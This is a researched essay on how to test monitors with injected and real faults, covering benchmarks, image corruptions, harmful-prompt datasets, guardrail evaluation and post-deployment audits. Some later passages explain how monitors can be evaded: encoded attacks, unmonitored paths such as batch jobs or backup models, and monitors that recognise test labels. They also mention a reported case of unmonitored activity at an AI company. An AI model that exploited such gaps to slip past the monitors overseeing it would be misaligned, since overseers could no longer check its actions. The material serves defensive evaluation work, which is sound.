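In *Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?* (2014), Just, Jalali and colleagues examined whether planted software faults resemble real ones. They collected 357 real faults from five open-source programs and planted mutants, which are small automatic changes to the code, such as replacing a plus with a minus. For 73% of the real faults, the tests that exposed the fault also caught mutants that the earlier tests had missed. Engineers who improve their tests to catch more mutants will therefore often catch more real faults too.

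*On Fault Representativeness of Software Fault Injection* (Natella, Cotroneo and colleagues, 2013) reports more than 3.8 million fault-injection experiments on three real systems. The systems' regression tests, which developers rerun after every change, consistently detected up to 72% of the injected faults. Real faults this easy to detect would rarely reach users, because developers would already have fixed them.

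The results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Planted faults can show which of two test suites is better even when they are too easy to detect to show how many real faults either suite would miss. The same may be true for monitors. A tester can guard against overly easy faults by first running the system's existing checks, such as a limit on file size or a test for missing values. Any injected fault that those checks stop would not reach the monitor in production, so it belongs in a separate result.

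### Anomalies that one line of code can find

The best-known criticism of unrealistic test data is Wu and Keogh's *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed* (2020), which examined the public time-series collections that researchers used most, including those from Yahoo, NASA and the software company Numenta. Wu and Keogh call a problem trivial if one line of code can solve it using only basic operations such as a mean, a maximum or the difference between neighbouring readings.

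Their simplest rule flags a reading *x*ₜ if it differs too much from the one before:

|*x*ₜ − *x*ₜ₋₁| > *b*.

A more flexible version of the rule also accounts for how much recent readings have varied. With settings chosen separately for each of Yahoo's 367 series, one-line rules solved 316 (86%), and 193 of those needed only a suitable value of *b*. The rules solved 66% of the 67 series recorded from real systems and 91% of the 300 artificial ones, so the artificial anomalies were easier to detect.

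Wu and Keogh chose the settings separately for each series, with the labels available, so the 86% doesn't show how well a one-line monitor would do in use. In the Numenta forum thread *Current Time Series Anomaly Detection Benchmarks are Flawed*, named after the paper, one user objected that a fair test would run the same line on all 58 of Numenta's series. The objection is sound for comparisons with real monitors, but the Yahoo series are still a poor test of sophisticated methods, because those methods have little chance to show an advantage when an anomaly stands out on such a simple measure.

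Wu and Keogh found three other flaws. Some labels look wrong. In one Yahoo series, only one of two nearly identical sudden drops is labeled as an anomaly. Many recordings end soon after a failure, so a rule that always flags the last reading has a good chance of being right. Anomalies are also far too common in some series, making up more than half of the test data in a few of NASA's. This makes the task easier and inflates precision. Lyu found that the typical share of anomalous readings ranged from 2.1% to 10.0% across several popular collections, compared with 0.34% in the archive Wu and Keogh built as a replacement.

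Data from many sensors isn't necessarily harder to monitor. *PATH* (2024) reports that a single measurement reveals 65% of the anomalous readings in SWaT, a widely used set of industrial sensor data. It also cites a finding that most anomalies in SWaT and two similar collections affect individual measurements, but *TSQAgent* (2026) describes the anomalies in SWaT as correlated changes across several sensors. The descriptions could apply to different incidents, but a monitor can evidently score well on SWaT without modeling how the sensors relate to each other.

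The replacement archive has also drawn criticism. It contains 250 series with exactly one anomaly each, and *Is it worth it?* (2022) notes that most of those anomalies are artificial. Liu and Paparrizos (2024), in *The Elephant in the Room*, argue that having one anomaly per series isn't representative, because real recordings usually contain several. Marking only the most prominent one also leaves other suspicious stretches labelled as normal. They also defend trivial anomalies, arguing that sophisticated methods sometimes miss them.

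Some of the original criticism may also have been too harsh. *Unsupervised Model Selection for Time-series Anomaly Detection* (2022) reviews the server data that Wu and Keogh had criticised and concludes that most of the labels are accurate.

Liu and Paparrizos assembled 1,070 series from 40 datasets and checked the labels using both human judgement and existing detectors. Simple statistical methods often beat neural networks on this collection, but the selection may have favoured easy anomalies. When they split recordings from many sensors into single series, they kept those on which the best existing detector scored in the top 40%. A low score can mean that the label is wrong, but it can also mean that the anomaly is real and no existing detector can find it, which is the kind of case a new monitor most needs to be tested on.

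Trivial faults belong in the test as a minimum that any monitor must pass, but they shouldn't dominate the score. To check whether they do, the tester can choose one value of *b* on the tuning data and run the one-line rule on the final test. If the rule catches 75% of the faults and the monitor catches 80% at the same false-alarm rate, most of the monitor's score comes from faults the rule could also catch.

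Training on artificial faults raises the same concern. *TSQAgent* trains a language model to recognise defects in time series using synthetic examples. The training improved the model's results on real data from industrial plants and a spacecraft, but the model identified the type of defect less accurately on that data than on the synthetic test. The researchers suggest that the synthetic examples may not cover the complex, correlated faults that occur in real systems.

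### Faults that stay where the tester put them

Faults injected into a running system can also be too simple. *Rethinking the Evaluation of Microservice RCA with a Fault Propagation-Aware Benchmark* (Fang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) studies methods for finding which of many connected programs, or services, caused a failure. Unlike monitors, these methods run after something has gone wrong, but testers evaluate them with the same kinds of injected fault.

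Fang and colleagues wrote a deliberately crude method for finding the service that caused a failure. It raises an alert when a measurement exceeds its usual range, when a service becomes much slower or when words such as "ERROR" become frequent in its logs. It then picks the service with the most alerts. On seven of 11 public test sets, it picked the correct service more often than the published method they compared it with. On one of those sets, it was correct 83% of the time, compared with 50% for the published method. It did clearly worse on two sets, where they suspect that the published method benefited from similar patterns in the training and test data.

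They then examined the 737 injected faults in those sets:

| Where clear symptoms appeared | Share of faults |
|---|---|
| Only in the service with the injected fault | 68% |
| In no service | 18% |
| More strongly in other services | 14% |

In a real failure, a slow database may show few symptoms while the services waiting for it produce thousands of errors. Only the last row resembles that situation. The first row favors any method that looks for the most unusual service, and the middle row contains little information that any method could use.

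To build a harder test, Fang and colleagues injected 9,152 faults into a simulated train-ticket service made up of 50 smaller services, and varied the workload from simulated customers. They kept only the 1,430 faults (16%) that made requests fail or slow down noticeably for those customers. On average, 11 published methods named the right service in 21% of these cases, and the best did so in 37%.

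Some methods failed because they assume that the number of requests stays steady during a failure, when in fact it varied with ordinary changes in workload. Others failed because an important service recorded too little data, which Fang and colleagues say is common in production.

The low scores show that methods that did well on the older test sets did poorly on a more demanding one, but they don't show how the methods would perform in a real company. The researchers acknowledge that their mix of faults may not match that of production incidents. Their check also removes subtle faults that harm the system before customers notice, and a test of an early-warning monitor needs to include those faults. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* also cautions that results on synthetic data may not reflect performance in real systems.

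### Synthetic and natural changes to images

Researchers have directly compared image models' performance on synthetic changes with their performance on real ones. These studies tested the models themselves, not monitors, and two large studies seem to disagree.

In *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020) tested 204 image classifiers. One of their tests of natural changes used ImageNetV2, a set of new photographs that other researchers had collected by repeating the procedure behind the standard ImageNet test set. The new photographs were unaltered, but every ordinary classifier did worse on them than on the original test set.

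A classifier that is better on the old photographs is usually better on the new ones too, so Taori and colleagues removed this effect. They fitted a curve that predicts accuracy on the new photographs from accuracy on the old ones, using ordinary classifiers. Effective robustness is the amount by which a classifier beats the prediction:

effective robustness = accuracy on new photographs − accuracy predicted from old photographs.

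If ordinary classifiers that get 80% of the old photographs right typically get 69% of the new ones right, a classifier that scores 80% and 71% has an effective robustness of two percentage points. One that scores 90% and 76% does better on both sets but may have no effective robustness.

Classifiers with high effective robustness to noise, blur and artificial weather often lacked it on the new photographs. The correlation was only 0.24, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no linear relationship, so robustness to artificial corruptions accounted for about 6% of the variation. For adversarial inputs, the correlation was −0.05. Some individual corruptions, such as blur and changes in brightness, were better predictors than the average, but none was consistently good.

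In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) reached a more favourable conclusion. They tested models that label every pixel of a street scene as road, car, pedestrian and so on. They compared each model's performance on artificially altered photographs with its performance on real photographs of similar streets at night and in fog, rain and snow.

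| Artificial change | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 changes | All conditions | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial frost was a better guide to real fog than artificial fog was, so a transformation's name seems to be weak evidence of what it imitates. Appearance can also mislead, since the artificial snow worked best even though Agnihotri and colleagues say it looks different from real snow to people.

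The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Agnihotri and colleagues did not control for a model's general quality, so part of their high correlation may come from good models doing well on everything. Their real photographs also contained the kind of weather that the artificial changes imitate, while ImageNetV2 differs from the original in ways that are hard to name. A team choosing a model for snowy roads therefore has some reason to trust tests with artificial snow, but much less reason to trust such tests to show how the model will cope with a new camera supplier or another country.

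Error rates on artificial and real data can differ even when they are perfectly correlated. If every model made twice as many errors in real snow as in artificial snow, the artificial test would rank the models correctly but understate each model's real-snow error rate by half.

Artificial and real fog might cause the same number of model errors but affect the monitor's scores differently. A monitor that measures edge detail, for example, could respond to the texture of the artificial fog. Before relying on artificial fog, a tester should compare the monitor's scores on a few real foggy photographs with its scores on artificially fogged ones that cause a similar number of errors.

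### Attack prompts and ordinary conversations

Language-model testers often use public collections of harmful requests, such as AdvBench and HarmBench. Kaur compared these two with 9,089 real queries from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of chatbot conversations, using two similarity scores for pairs of prompts. One score compares the prompts' words, giving rare words more weight, and the other uses a neural network to compare their meanings.

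| Comparison | By words | By meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts within the benchmarks | 0.18 | 0.19 |
| Benchmark prompts and real queries | 0.057 | 0.055 |

The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to each other as to the real queries. Kaur concludes that the benchmarks don't represent ordinary traffic and cover only a narrow range of attacks. The evidence for the first conclusion is stronger. On measures that compare whole collections, AdvBench and HarmBench were about as far from each other as from the real queries, which suggests they overlap less than one might expect given their similar purposes.

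A benchmark's distance from ordinary traffic doesn't show how close it is to real attacks, as Kaur makes clear. Most people who use a chatbot want help with an email or some code, so realistic attacks ought to look different from their queries. Suppose prompts lie along a line, with ordinary queries at 0 and real attacks at 10. A benchmark at 9 and another at −9 are equally far from ordinary queries, but the first is 1 away from the real attacks and the second is 19 away.

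Researchers would need a large collection of real attacks to settle the question, and Kaur knows of none that is public. A company could build a private one from confirmed misuse of its own service, but it would contain only the attacks that somebody noticed.

Without such evidence, testers can infer little about production from a clean result, however many prompts the test contains. Suppose a monitor misses every attack written in a particular code, and such attacks make up 0.1% of the pool from which the test is drawn. The monitor has a 74% chance of catching all 300 attacks in a random sample. If half of the attacks in production use the code, the monitor will miss at least half of all production attacks. Testers should therefore report results separately for direct requests, role-play, encoded text and other languages, so that a change in the mix of attacks doesn't invalidate every figure.

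### What synthetic tests do better

Real data can't replace injection. Some real datasets, like Peysakhovich and Sieradzki's bank data, contain no confirmed faults, and some faults, such as a car failing to see a pedestrian, are too dangerous to wait for.

Injected anomalies also give testers more control. A tester can change one thing in a photograph and leave everything else alone, whereas a real foggy morning also brings different light, wet roads and less traffic. If the monitor raises an alarm in real fog, any of these could be the cause. Testers can also repeat a test exactly, so if the detection rate drops after a software update, the cause must be the update or randomness in the system, not different weather.

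With simulated data, developers can calculate how much a monitor could still improve. The best possible detector for the easier factory problem of Wheat and colleagues missed 7.4% of faulty products, so a monitor that missed 8% at the same false-alarm rate would have little room to improve. Nobody can calculate this limit for a real factory, because that requires knowing the exact formulas that generated the data.

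Synthetic tests are valuable even when they don't predict performance on natural changes. Taori and colleagues say they don't want their results to discourage work on adversarial inputs, which are a security problem whether or not they resemble natural changes.

It takes much less evidence to draw a conclusion from a monitor's failure on a synthetic test than from its success. Testers can claim that a monitor will catch 95% of faults in production only if they show that the test faults resemble the real ones in kind, severity and frequency. But one repeatable miss is enough to show that the monitor can miss a dangerous fault, as long as that fault could really happen.

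Kaur's calculation for harmful outputs also applies to inferring a monitor's overall miss rate from a single miss. If two monitors with miss rates of 0.1% and 0.05% are each tested on 520 independent injections, a run with no misses is 1.3 times as likely from the better monitor. A run with exactly one miss is 1.5 times as likely from the worse one, so the miss is slightly stronger evidence. With miss rates of 1% and 0.5%, a run with no misses is nearly 14 times as likely from the better monitor. Exactly one miss would also favour the better monitor, because the worse one would miss about five faults on average.

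Engineers still have to check that an injected fault could really happen. If a monitor misses a frozen camera feed, they have found something to fix, even if they don't know how often cameras freeze. But they may reasonably ignore a miss on an image with more noise than any working or broken camera produces.

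## Testing a monitor after deployment

A deployed monitor receives real inputs, both ordinary and faulty, so its owner no longer has to guess what they look like. But nobody knows which of the inputs the monitor let through were faulty. The table lists four ways to test it, from least to most risky.

| Method | Can measure | Can't measure |
|---|---|---|
| Replay past incidents | Whether the monitor would catch known failures | Failures that nobody noticed |
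| Run the monitor silently beside the system | Alarm rate, speed, share of alarms that are correct | Misses, effect of the response |
| Audit inputs that the monitor passed | Number of misses | Faults that are very rare or that reviewers can't recognise |
| Inject marked test cases into live traffic | Detection of known faults, including the human response | How common real faults are, or detection of faults unlike the test cases |

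### Replaying incidents and running silently

To replay an incident, the tester feeds the monitor the recorded inputs from before and during the failure, in their original order and at their original speed. If the monitor uses activations, the tester first has to run those inputs through the version of the model in service at the time. The replay should also include some ordinary days so the tester can count false alarms.

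Collections of incidents are usually small. A monitor that catches eight out of ten incidents could have a true detection rate anywhere from about 44% to 97%, even if the ten were a random sample of failures. The sample is rarely random, because teams mostly hear about failures that led to complaints or set off an earlier monitor. A recording of an incident also can't show what would have happened after the alarm.

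In silent running, the monitor receives live inputs and records its alarms, but nothing acts on them. This quickly shows whether a threshold chosen in the laboratory suits real traffic. If the tester expected alarms on 1% of inputs and the monitor flags 5%, ordinary inputs have probably changed.

Silent running also lets reviewers compare two monitors with little work, because they need to examine only the inputs that one monitor flags and the other passes. Suppose a new monitor flags 300 inputs that the current one passes, and 60 of them are real faults. The current monitor flags 200 that the new one passes, and 20 of those are real. The new monitor catches 40 more faults and raises 60 more false alarms. Each monitor's detection rate remains unknown, because nobody has examined the inputs that both passed.

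### Auditing the inputs it passed

Reviewers can estimate how many faults a monitor misses by examining a random sample of unflagged inputs. If they find three faults among 3,000 inputs, the estimate is about 1,000 misses per million unflagged inputs, but with so few faults the 95% interval runs from roughly 200 to 2,900. Finding 30 faults in a sample ten times as large would narrow the interval to about 670 to 1,430.

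To get a detection rate, the team divides the number of faults the monitor caught by the total number of faults, caught and missed. If the monitor catches 1,500 real faults and misses an estimated 1,000 for every million inputs it passes, its detection rate is 1,500 / 2,500, or 60%. Given the interval for the misses, the true rate could be anywhere from 34% to 88%.

A reviewer who mistakes one in every 1,000 harmless inputs for a fault would add about three false findings to the sample, as many as the audit found in total. A second person should therefore check every suspected fault.

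Many misses have scores just below the threshold, so auditors can find more of them by sampling that range more heavily. To correct for the uneven sampling, they then have to weight each fault they find by the number of inputs it represents. In this example, the team audits one in 20 of the inputs near the threshold and one in 490 of the rest.

| Score | Unflagged inputs | Inputs audited | Faults found | Each represents | Estimated misses |
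|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Just below the threshold | 20,000 | 1,000 | 40 | 20 | 800 |
| Lower | 980,000 | 2,000 | 1 | 490 | 490 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 3,000 | 41 | | 1,290 |

Without the correction, 41 faults in 3,000 inputs would suggest nearly 14,000 misses per million. The estimate for inputs near the threshold is now fairly precise, at roughly 600 to 1,100. By this estimate, lowering the threshold to flag all of those inputs would catch about 800 more faults but raise 20,000 more alarms.

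The estimate for the lower scores is very uncertain because it rests on a single fault. The team should still audit those inputs, because a fault that the monitor can't detect at all gets an ordinary score, and an audit of only inputs near the threshold would miss it.

### Fictional weapons in airport X-rays

Airports already test human monitors, the security officers who screen baggage, by injecting test cases into their live work. Threat image projection adds pre-recorded X-ray images of guns, bombs and knives to some of the X-ray images of passengers' baggage, typically 1% to 4%. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button, and the system immediately shows whether the item was fake. If it was, the screener examines the image again without it, in case the bag also contains a real weapon.

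The fictional items serve partly to keep screeners alert, because people are more likely to miss things that rarely appear. The people who audit software have the same weakness, though the software itself doesn't. In the random audit above, reviewers had to find a handful of faults among 3,000 inputs. The tester could add known faults to those inputs to see how many the reviewers overlook. If they find 80% of the known faults, then the three real faults they found imply about 1,250 misses per million instead of 1,000.

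Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million fictional threats shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. They wanted to know how many a screener must see before the score is reliable, where reliability means the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between screeners. About 100 were enough for a reliability of 0.7, which is adequate for a first indication. If the reliability is *r*, showing *k* times as many images raises it to

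*kr* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*),

so doubling the number of images raises 0.7 to 0.82. The researchers recommend at least 0.8 when a low score has consequences, such as compulsory retraining.

The scores also predicted performance in covert tests, in which people tried to carry real prohibited items through the checkpoint. A screener whose score was one standard deviation higher had 46% better odds of finding the item. But screeners found a smaller share of the items in the covert tests (79%) than of the fictional ones. Fictional threats are therefore a reasonable way to compare screeners or follow changes over time, but their detection rates overstate how many real threats screeners would catch.

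One possible reason is that some of the images look unrealistic. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), screeners rated 600 of the images and judged that 34% had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats in bags.

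These flaws seem to explain little of the difference. Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2025) ran a later experiment with the same images, reported in *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening*, and found that threats were easier to spot when they lay at an odd angle to everything around them. They estimate that without this flaw, the airport's miss rate would rise only from 11.7% to 12.8%. The estimate doesn't cover unlikely scenes, which may matter more.

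Screeners' scores rose over the four years at the airport Buser and colleagues studied, but the data can't show whether the screeners had improved or had come to recognise the images. The airport replaced at least 10% of its images each year. Buser and colleagues recommend replacing more of the easy ones when the average detection rate approaches 90%. The system also couldn't measure false alarms, because it recorded only the total number of real bags that screeners rejected, and they rejected many of those for ordinary reasons such as oversized liquids.

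### Injecting faults into live services

In chaos engineering, software companies deliberately break parts of their live services to see whether the rest keeps working. The precautions they take also suit tests of a deployed monitor.

*A Platform for Automating Chaos Experiments* (2017) describes how Netflix limits the damage. In its example, an engineer diverts 0.3% of requests for 30 minutes. Half go to a normal copy of the server and half to a copy on which every call to one other service fails, so the engineer can compare the two groups under the same conditions. Throughout the experiment, the platform checks for significant harm to customers, according to *Automating chaos experiments in production* (2019). Afterwards, the platform stops the diversion and the faults, and shuts down both copies.

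Using a small share of traffic limits the harm but also provides less evidence. If the service receives a million requests an hour, each group gets about 750 in half an hour. A rise in failed requests from 1% to 2% would mean about 15 failures instead of seven or eight, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Containment can also fail. *Minimize Blast Radius*, an O'Reilly chapter on chaos engineering, reports that cascading failures spread some experiments beyond the small percentage of users they were meant for, and that engineers had to stop those experiments in an emergency. Somebody should therefore be ready to stop the test at any moment. Some faults, such as a misleading sticker on a public road, shouldn't be tested live at all.

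Every test case needs a label that follows it through the system. Uber uses labels to route requests and to keep tests, trial releases and shadow systems apart. *Simplifying Developer Testing Through SLATE*, from Uber, describes services that treat labelled and unlabelled requests alike, and logging and alerting systems that read the label so that a failed test doesn't page an engineer.

The monitor must not see the label that marks an input as a test, or it could detect the test instead of the fault. Suppressing the page to the engineer is sensible for routine tests, but those tests don't show whether the engineer would have responded. To test that too, the tester can let the alarm through and tell the engineer it was a test as soon as they respond, as airports do with baggage screeners.

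For a monitor, the whole procedure could be:

1. Set a limit on the number of test cases, the duration and the harm that will end the test early.
2. Block any real-world effect after the point where the monitor acts, for example by sending test payments to a dummy account.
3. Inject the labelled cases, confirm that each fault took effect, and record the alarm and the response.
4. Remove the faults, then check that the system behaves as it did before.
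5. Exclude the labelled cases from training data, incident counts and any statistics that the monitor uses to adjust itself.

Testers can easily forget to filter test cases out of the monitor's reports. If 100 inputs per million are really faulty and the tester adds 1,000 more, an unfiltered report would show eleven times the true number. The test could also weaken the monitor. If the monitor adjusts its threshold to flag the highest-scoring 0.1% of inputs, or 1,000 per million, and 500 test cases get very high scores, only 500 alarms remain for everything else. If developers later retrain the monitor on the test cases, it may learn to recognise those specific cases, so the next test would need new ones.

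### Estimating performance without labels

Audits are impossible if nobody may read the inputs, and slow if the true answers arrive months later, so teams often watch for changes in the data instead. Leest, Raibulet and colleagues (2025) warn in *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* that some changes are harmless and some failures cause no detectable change. In their example, young people's visits to a website suddenly drop. The cause could be an advertising campaign for older shoppers, a competitor's sale or a broken data feed. The drift alarm looks the same in each case, but the campaign needs no action, the sale may require retraining and the feed needs repair.

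In *CorrectGuard* (October 2026), Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman try to predict whether each decision by a guardrail model is correct. Their method is for services whose privacy rules stop staff from reading prompts. A separate evaluator model, which has learned from public prompts with known labels, receives the prompt and the guardrail's decision and judges whether the decision is right. The researchers used 13 public datasets and held out each in turn. The table shows how often the best evaluator judged correctly, compared with always trusting the guardrail.

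| Guardrail | Trusting every decision | Best evaluator | Datasets with a gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 2B | 58% | 84% | 11 of 13 |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 68% | 79% | 6 of 13 |
| GPT-OSS-Safeguard-20B | 69% | 83% | 9 of 13 |

These evaluators were all versions of GPT-5.4 with ten labelled examples in the prompt, and they gave only a verdict. Smaller evaluators also gave a probability that the decision was right, which was useful for ranking the decisions. For the best of these smaller evaluators, the 37.5% to 52% of decisions with the highest probabilities had an error rate of 15%, compared with an error rate of 33% to 44% for all decisions.

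On unfamiliar datasets, even the best evaluator's probabilities differed from the actual accuracy by about 20 percentage points on average. Faulkner and colleagues therefore recommend the method for ranking decisions but not for estimating a guardrail's overall accuracy. If the rules allow people to read a few prompts, the ranking can show which decisions to audit most heavily. Correcting for the uneven sampling would then give a sound estimate of overall accuracy, even if the probabilities were wrong.

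Under some rules, other models can't see the text either. When the evaluator received only a scrambled numerical representation of each prompt, its advantage over trusting the guardrail nearly disappeared, ranging from −0.5 to 3.1 percentage points.

Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025), in *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, try to detect when a model has become less accurate, without estimating how accurate it is. Their method relies on disagreement between slightly different versions of the model:

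1. Train the model with a final layer that holds a range of plausible weights. Each random draw from that range gives a variant of the model.
2. Take a batch of familiar inputs and find the variant that disagrees with the main model most often. Record its disagreement rate, and repeat for many batches.
3. After deployment, calculate the same figure for a batch of live inputs. Raise an alarm if it is higher than the figures for 90% of the familiar batches.

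The 90% setting allows false alarms on about 10% of batches when nothing has changed, so a team checking one batch a day could expect about three a month. The researchers tested the method on three datasets where the model was known to do worse.

| Data | Detection rate, 10 inputs | Detection rate, 50 inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Heart-disease records from other hospitals | 38% | 69% |
| A newer set of small photographs | 40% | 74% |
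| Tissue images from other hospitals | 89% | 99% |

The heart-disease results varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 33 percentage points for batches of 50. But the method avoided needless alarms on hospital patient records from after 2018, where a model trained on earlier patients still worked well.

The mathematical argument for the method assumes that the correct answer for an input stays the same. If a country switched its speed limits from miles to kilometres per hour, a sign showing 50 could look the same but mean something else. Every variant would agree on the old meaning, so the method would raise no alarm.

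The argument also requires the live data not to differ too much from the familiar data. Let κ be the limit on that difference, measured as the largest gap between any event's probabilities under the two distributions, and let ε be the models' error rate on familiar data. A rise in disagreement proves that accuracy has fallen only if it is at least 2(κ + ε). With κ = 0.1 and ε = 0.05, disagreement would have to rise by at least 30 percentage points. A smaller rise may still be a useful warning, but it doesn't prove that accuracy has fallen.

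The method can also fail if the variants disagree as much on familiar inputs as on live ones. The detection rate then stays close to the false-alarm rate, no matter how many inputs the team collects. Nguyen and colleagues show that this failure is less likely when the original model is accurate.

A team could apply the same method to a monitor by treating it as a classifier with two outputs, alarm and no alarm. The method would be a poor defence against attackers, because a new attack that every variant classified as no alarm would cause no disagreement between them.

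### Checking that every path has a monitor

All these methods can miss inputs that never reach the monitor. A company might monitor its main service but forget overnight batch jobs, requests retried after an error, or the backup model that takes over during an outage. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in October 2026 that it had found unmonitored activity at OpenAI.

A coverage check starts from the model's records, because the monitor can't log an input it never received. The tester gives each call to the model an identifier and looks for a matching score in the monitor's log. Suppose the model handled a million calls and the monitor scored 940,000. If faults are equally common in scored and unscored calls, a monitor that detects 95% of faults in the calls it scores catches only 89% of all faults. An attacker who finds the unmonitored path can avoid the monitor completely.

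Matching the records doesn't prove that an alarm would have any effect, so the tester should also send an obvious fault, such as an all-black image, down every path and follow it through to the response. Repeating this test daily would quickly reveal a path that an update had disconnected. The tester should also switch the monitor off briefly in a test copy of the system to see whether inputs then pass unchecked.

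### When to test again

Some changes call for a complete retest, while others need only part of one.

| Event | What to repeat |
|---|---|
| New version of the model or monitor | Error labels, choice of threshold, injection tests and coverage check |
| New threshold | Detection and false-alarm rates, calculated from stored scores |
| New kind of traffic, such as another country or customer group | Silent run for false alarms, then a new audit |
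| Incident | Replay, injection of similar faults, and a search for earlier cases that the monitor passed |

Retesting a monitor takes the least work when only its threshold has changed. The scores stay the same, so the tester only has to recount how many cases are flagged, using cases held back from tuning.

Traffic can also change without any announcement, so a team needs regular audits. An unexplained rise or fall in the daily number of alarms is a reason to hold the next audit early. A fall could mean that there are fewer faults, that attackers have found a way past the monitor, or that part of the system is no longer connected to it.

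After an incident, developers usually adjust the monitor until it catches the recorded failure. Replaying that recording can show that the fix still works, but it is no longer a fair test of whether the monitor would catch the next failure of the same kind. The tester needs variations of the failure that the developers haven't seen.
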